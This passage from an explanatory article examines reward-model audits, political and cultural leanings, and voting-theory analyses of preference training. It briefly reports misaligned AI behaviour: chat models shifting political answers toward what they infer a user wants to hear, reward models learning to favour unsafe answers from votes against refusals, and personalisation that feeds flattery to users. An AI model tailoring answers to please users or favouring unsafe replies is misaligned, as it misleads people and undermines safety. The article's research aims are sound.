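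EloEverything's visitors are volunteers and don't represent any public. Movva and colleagues also question how far results from one-word answers apply to ordinary requests. An assistant will hardly ever name an ethnic group as the greatest thing ever, whatever reward that answer gets. The penalty could matter more if it makes a model avoid mentioning a group in a history lesson, but a one-word test can't show whether it does.

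### Reward models and opinion polls

Opinion polls offer a more direct comparison with known groups of people. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put 493 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center to seven open reward models, along with conversations from PRISM. A reward model can't answer a question, but it can score every answer on offer. Elle turned the scores into shares by making each share proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two answers. The agreement between a model and a group is then

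$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{D(\text{model's shares},\ \text{group's shares})}{D_{\max}} \right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $D$ is the distance between two sets of shares, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance. A perfect match scores 1. For answers on a scale, such as "very good" to "very bad", $D$ measures how much of the total must move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set of shares into the other. Suppose a question has a liberal and a conservative answer, and the model scores the liberal one 0.2 higher, which gives shares of 55% and 45%. If 90% of a group gave the liberal answer, the distance is 0.35 and the agreement is 0.65.

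Agreement with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for a model called Beaver to 0.930 for one of OpenAssistant's. Agreement varied more by model than by group. But when Elle ranked 60 American groups by how well each of the seven models matched them, the rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. People with incomes below $30,000 ranked high, and people with strong political ideologies ranked low. Elle concludes that the models best match Southerners with less formal education.

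That conclusion is one of the less certain parts of the ranking. The models were similar in which income groups they matched best (0.91), but much less similar for education (0.42) and region (0.45), and with only four regions to rank, chance strongly affects the regional result. Each group also seems to be defined by a single trait. If so, the audit found that the models matched Southerners and, separately, less educated people, which doesn't show that they matched less educated Southerners.

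It is also doubtful that all seven models understood the questions. In a test of stereotypes, three of them showed little preference among a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a dog that wants a walk. In another test, the right answer was often that the passage didn't identify who was guilty, and Beaver never scored that answer highest. Telling the models to judge as a member of a particular group barely changed how well their judgments matched that group's views.

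### Southern, left-leaning or secular?

Other tests had different results. The Community Alignment team, which also surveyed 15,000 people, found that chat models tend to give secular answers that favour self-expression, which hardly fits the stereotype of the less educated South. For an earlier audit of reward models, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three open reward models they tested gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score.

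Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of base model and four datasets of facts, from which they had removed the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still favoured the left-leaning statements. The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, while on taxes both kinds of reward model preferred the right-leaning statements. Differences in wording could explain the lean in only one of the four datasets, and the researchers do not settle where it comes from. It may come from the base models, since pairs about everyday facts contain little that would change a political leaning the model already had.

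Chat models lean left too, but how far depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six of them, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and found all six left of centre on three tests. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the answers moved to the right, and the models that had leaned furthest left moved the most. Some of the lean these tests measure may therefore reflect what the models infer about the kind of person giving the test.

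Studies have variously found Southern, left-leaning and secular views, and differences between the models tested might explain some of this variation. Elle's seven reward models are small and ran in 2024, while some of the chat models are much larger and newer. But results also differed for the same model. UltraRM, which Cui and colleagues released with UltraFeedback, leaned left in Fulay's audit and belonged to the set that best matched less educated Southerners in Elle's.

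The questions also differ. Many of Pew's questions don't divide neatly into left and right, such as whether a robot will be doing your job in 30 years. A model could agree with Southerners about robots and with liberals about the climate.

The measures probably explain more. Elle's formula compares the model's shares with a group's, and the shares depend on the size of the reward gaps as well as their direction. The table continues the example with a liberal and a conservative answer. The second reward model has the same preference as the first, but all its rewards are ten times as large:

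| Group | Gave the liberal answer | Agreement, reward gap 0.2 | Agreement, reward gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly liberal | 90% | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Evenly split | 50% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Mostly conservative | 10% | 0.55 | 0.22 |

When the gaps between its scores are small, a reward model that prefers the liberal answer looks most like the people who are evenly split. The scale of a reward is largely arbitrary, because multiplying both the rewards and the penalty $\lambda$ by ten produces the same assistant. The scale also varies between reward models, whose spreads of scores differed more than a hundredfold in the one-word search.

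Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found the same problem in 43 language models. After they corrected for the models' tendency to favour certain positions and labels, such as the answer marked "A", the answers were close to evenly spread. The models therefore seemed to represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. In Pew's surveys, these included people with low incomes and political moderates, which fits Elle's ranking. GPT-4 was the model most similar to people, but even its answers were closer to the American census than to an even spread on only 6 of 25 questions. The study didn't test reward models, but Elle could run the same check by adding an imaginary group that splits evenly on every question.

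If reward gaps are small, all three findings can be true of the same training process. If an assistant starts evenly divided between the liberal and the conservative answer, a reward gap of 0.2 in favour of the liberal answer, with $\lambda = 0.1$, makes it give that answer 88% of the time. The reward model would match divided groups best in Elle's test and lean left in Fulay's, and the assistant trained with it would look firmly liberal. A small gap in favour of secular answers would work the same way. This is only a calculation, and testing it would require the size of the reward gap on each question.

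### From an audit to an assistant

Two reward models that rank answers the same way can train different assistants, contrary to what Elle argues, because the result also depends on the size of the reward gaps, the penalty $\lambda$ and the assistant's starting point. In the grief example, the same small gap against religious replies can nearly eliminate them or barely reduce them, depending on $\lambda$. An audit of the reward model alone can't distinguish between these cases. An audit of the data is even less direct, since the reward model may miss or exaggerate what the raters preferred.

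Movva and colleagues traced one preference, a dislike of refusals, from Chatbot Arena votes into a reward model. They trained the model on the votes and gave it a safety test on which guessing would score 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the strongest dislike of refusals and trained again. The safety score rose to 46.2%, with no loss on the other parts of the test. Only the labels had changed, so this is much stronger evidence than a correlation. They also cite earlier work in which training on Arena votes made language models less safe, so this preference probably reaches the finished assistant.

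Reversing such votes also changed the Arena's ranking of finished models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Visitors' dislike of refusals can therefore influence which model a company picks even if nobody trains on their votes.

On religion, politics and attitudes to social groups, these audits provide evidence only about reward models, not the language models trained with them. Elle leaves training language models and measuring their behaviour to future work. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how the leanings they found interact with the starting model and the penalty applied during training.

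## Can one reward serve people who disagree?

Even a reward model that captured every rater's view perfectly would have to give each answer a single score. If the raters disagree, training has to merge their rankings into one, and different ways of merging them can favour different answers.

### An election with two winners

In a hypothetical example, raters rank three replies to the grieving user. Reply A is secular, reply B asks what would help, and reply C offers prayer. Sixty percent of the raters rank them A, B, C. The other 40%, who are religious but like to be asked first, rank them B, C, A.

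| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% to 40% |
| A against C | A wins 60% to 40% |
| B against C | B wins 100% to 0% |

A wins both of its contests, so a series of head-to-head votes would elect it. Suppose a developer shows raters all three pairs equally often and fits one Bradley–Terry reward to their choices. The rewards rank the replies by their total share of wins, which is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 for B, and 0.4 for C. B gets the highest reward, 1.55, compared with 1.24 for A and 0 for C. From these rewards, the formula predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B.

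If the assistant starts by giving each reply a third of the time, training with $\lambda = 0.1$ makes it give B about 95% of the time. If the developer leaves out the prayer reply and starts from an even split between A and B, the assistant ends up giving A 98% of the time, though no rater has changed their mind. Whoever picks the candidate replies can therefore determine which one wins, even by including or leaving out a reply that the trained assistant would almost never give.

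Many people would say B deserves to win, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this way of counting favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. Critics complain that it favours bland answers for the same reason.

But B's win also depends on how many versions of each reply the raters see. Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the candidates include four nearly identical secular replies, and raters split evenly when they compare two of them. Each secular reply now has a total of 2.7 and B has 2.6, so a secular reply wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near copies. To use it, a developer has to choose how to measure the similarity between answers.

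### The voting rule inside the formula

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the grief election is an instance of a general rule. Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that scores each answer by its average share of wins against the other answers. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair is equally likely to be shown, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

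The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, the wins that the formula predicts for an answer add up to the wins it actually had:

$$\sum_{z} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} = \sum_{z} P(y \text{ beats } z)$$

Here $z$ runs over the other candidates. For B, the predicted shares are 0.58 against A and 0.82 against C, which add up to the actual total of 1.4. An answer with a higher total needs a higher reward to match it.

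A developer can switch to another voting rule without noticing. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice on each pair of answers and treat the rest as noise. The reward then ranks answers by how many contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Dropping the minority's choices therefore changes the winner to A, which wins two contests, while B wins one and C wins none.

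Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the raters are or which instructions they received. In their example, a company trains a college-advice chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. If including the information lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and raises it by fifty points for the other 20%, average satisfaction rises by 9.2 points, but users prefer answers without the information in 80% of comparisons.

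A comparison records which answer a person prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. The researchers proved that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. They also found that the reward ranks answers by average benefit if people's disagreements are distributed the same way for every answer. That may be roughly true of disagreements about which explanation is clearer, but it isn't true of the grant.

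The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the grief election, if just over a third of the secular raters pretended to prefer the prayer reply to B, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Paid raters seldom know how others will vote or care much about the result, but an organised group of volunteers in an open project might know and care.

### When a reward ignores everyone

Real reward models can't give each answer any score they like, because they use the same parameters to score all of them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple version of this. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these. They then set two requirements, which voting theorists call axioms:

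- If every rater prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher reward.
- If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to produce that ranking, it should do so.

They proved that Bradley–Terry training and a broad class of similar methods violate both requirements in some cases. Violating the unanimity requirement is more surprising, since every standard voting method satisfies it. It can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons. If two answers have almost the same features, the comparison between them hardly affects the weights, even if raters are unanimous. Larger disputes over other answers determine the weights, and those weights can put the two answers in the wrong order.

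The proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Ge and colleagues also held the model's features fixed, whereas most reward models learn them during training. Halpern and colleagues report, however, that later work found the same failure in richer models. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violated the requirements less often than Bradley–Terry on synthetic and real preference data.

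### How much satisfaction is lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far preference training can fall short of the best average result for users. In their model, each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, where a higher $k$ means that choices follow values more closely. At $k = 5$, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. They measure the shortfall as distortion, which is the best possible average value divided by the average value that training achieves.

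If each user supplies one comparison and there are many candidate answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

At $k = 5$, $D$ is about 2.5, so the best guarantee is 39% of the achievable average. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this guarantee. Instead of scoring answers, it looks for a model whose answers would, on average, win or tie in votes against those of any rival model. For training with a single reward, including DPO, the researchers could prove only that the distortion is at most $D^2$, or 6.4, which guarantees 16%. They also showed that its worst-case distortion is greater than $D$.

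Those figures assume no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the worst case for a single reward grows exponentially with $k$ when raters compare answers very different from those the starting model usually writes. The researchers don't know how bad the worst case is when raters compare answers like the starting model's own. An open project that trains on somebody else's old preference pairs is closer to the first situation.

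Nash learning has a better guarantee than the ordinary reward, but it can still produce a worse result. In the grief election, it would always pick A, because A beats each of the others. Suppose secular raters value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while religious raters value B at 1 and A at 0. A then averages 0.60 and B averages 0.94, so the ordinary reward does much better here.

### Choosing the rule openly

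Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that since developers already combine people's preferences, they should do it openly. Developers can use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to understand how different rules for combining preferences behave. The researchers expect this to make the results fairer and more acceptable to the public, and to improve answers on factual matters, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

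Their example shows how much the rule matters. Of 23 voters ranking three options from best to worst, four choose ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), so every option loses to another.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Borda count | C wins |
| Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places | A wins |
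| Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority | B wins |
| Nash learning without a penalty | A mixture: 64% B, 27% A, 9% C |

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule for ranking three or more options handles every possible set of individual rankings, always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, then a third option must sometimes affect how it orders two others. Replacing the Borda count therefore can't remove all the influence of whoever picks the candidates, but it can change how that influence works.

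Conitzer and colleagues propose having several people rank the same answers, then merging their rankings by a published rule before the reward model is trained on them. OpenAssistant had already done much the same, merging three volunteers' rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and a rule could combine its predictions for a simulated public. This would help correct for an unrepresentative group of raters, but the developer would be relying on predictions about people who had not been asked.

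The theory shows what each rule does but not which one is fair. If a project publishes each rater's judgements separately, critics can at least apply another rule and see what changes. This isn't possible with the many datasets that contain only one judgement per pair and don't identify the rater.

### Answers that raters never see

No voting rule can elect an answer that isn't among the candidates. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, illustrates this with an example much like that of the grieving user. The team, most of whom worked at Meta, first presented their Community Alignment project in 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026.

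They began by surveying 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each. Most sets of answers varied along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from a worldwide survey of values. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. Each of these sets had one answer from each end of its scale, a balanced answer, and an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

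People differed widely within each of the five countries, but the countries looked similar overall. The team gave the same prompts to 21 leading models and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. In English, nearly all the models favoured secular and self-expression values, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. In Hindi, some models' scores shifted towards traditional and survival values.

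The 41% comes from scores that leave out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it doesn't measure how many people like the models' answers. Americans chose the Llama answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The team excluded these choices because Llama's answer usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options. This makes sense for measuring people's values, but it omits much of the evidence that people were content with ordinary answers. When those choices were included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, though many remained on the survival side.

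### Asking for different answers

The team also tested whether the choice of candidate answers limits what a model can learn. They took prompts from PRISM, whose participants had started conversations about their values, and prepared three sets of answers. The first had four answers per prompt that Llama 3.3 had written independently. The second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models. For the third, they asked Llama to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in the group makes another of the same kind less likely.

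GPT-4o then picked the answer in each group that best fitted a target value, and the team trained Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model beat its original version on the target value after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A score of 50% means no change.

| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models | One model, deliberately varied answers |
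|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The same judge applied the same standard throughout, so this is good evidence that the candidate answers made the difference. The team used three training methods on two sizes of Llama. The varied answers worked best in all 24 combinations of value, method and size, with scores from 55% to 96%. With ordinary answers, no trained model scored above 65% on traditional or survival values. Showing a model examples of preferred answers in its prompt worked less well, and for survival values it sometimes made the smaller model worse.

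With ordinary sampling, only 15% of groups of four answers included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival answer. Asking for diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Making the model choose its words more randomly didn't reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

This remedy takes little effort, since adding one sentence to a prompt worked better than collecting answers from 21 models. But what counts as diverse still depends on Llama, and a view that Llama never writes can't be chosen. The experiment also covered only two scales of values and used an AI judge instead of human raters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the remedy is weaker than their evidence for the problem.

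Zhang and colleagues used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. They told raters to rely on their own opinions, whereas OpenAssistant had told its volunteers to set theirs aside. The typical rater made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Developers can therefore use the data to test different voting rules or learn what individuals want.

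The data has gaps, though. The team excluded politics, emotional health and human rights from the prompts it generated for many people to judge. Raters could raise such topics in their own prompts, but those prompts don't show how a whole group would divide over the same answers. All raters also needed some English, and they were more educated than the team had intended.

### What each remedy leaves to decide

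Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for methods that try to serve people with different values. The methods replace the single ranking in different ways, and each leaves some choices to whoever uses it:

| Remedy | How it works | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards | Train a reward for each group of raters | How to divide people into groups, and which reward each user gets |
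| Protecting the worst-off | Pick the answer that is best for the least satisfied group | Which groups count, and how to compare their satisfaction |
| Personalisation | Adjust a shared reward to each user | What the model may infer about users, and where adaptation stops |
| A range of views | Present several views in one answer | Which views to include |

If each group in the grief election had its own reward, secular mourners would get their first choice, A, and religious mourners would get theirs, B. But the assistant would have to know who is religious. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers typically group people by demographics or by patterns in their choices. If they use demographics, an atheist from a religious region could get the wrong reply.

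Some of the same researchers developed a way to avoid fixed groups. They fit a small set of rewards that together reproduce the raters' split, and the assistant can then pick one of these rewards at random. In the grief example, it might give A 60% of the time and B 40%. This represents both groups over many conversations, but a religious mourner who asks once would probably get the reply they like less.

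Protecting the worst-off group would favour B, which both groups find acceptable, but it usually requires more than one comparison per rater. If two responses each win half of their comparisons, everyone may be indifferent, or half the raters may detest one response and half the other. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person can be enough to tell these cases apart. Community Alignment records which person made each choice, but Anthropic's HH-RLHF doesn't.

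This approach can also give a small group a veto. If the developer counts ten people who hate every mention of death as a group, their dissatisfaction could determine the reply for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

They tested a related form of caution on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when the two standards conflict. They then used prompts designed to defeat safety training and counted how often a reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one:

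| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores didn't help by itself. The improvement came from judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, at the lowest 1%. A developer has to choose that cut-off. The researchers tested only reward models, so we don't know how much safer an assistant trained this way would be.

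Personalisation avoids many compromises between users. A model can learn a few common kinds of preference from everyone, then use a handful of one person's choices to estimate how much each kind matters to them. PRISM suggests that this could help, since even the most popular model was people's favourite less than half the time. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Someone who likes flattery would get more of it. Personalisation also can't settle how a model should respond to requests that affect a third person, such as the target of a scam.

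When asked a disputed political question, an assistant could present several views. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a voting rule that picks several winners and listing them as typical answers. Someone still has to decide how many views to show and whether to include fringe ones. A list would also be out of place in some conversations, such as consoling someone whose mother has just died.

Other decisions can't be split between people who disagree, because a model either helps with a request or refuses. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group choosing a restaurant. Diners who disagree strongly can split up, and people could likewise build separate AI systems. But the researchers point out that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals could come into conflict.
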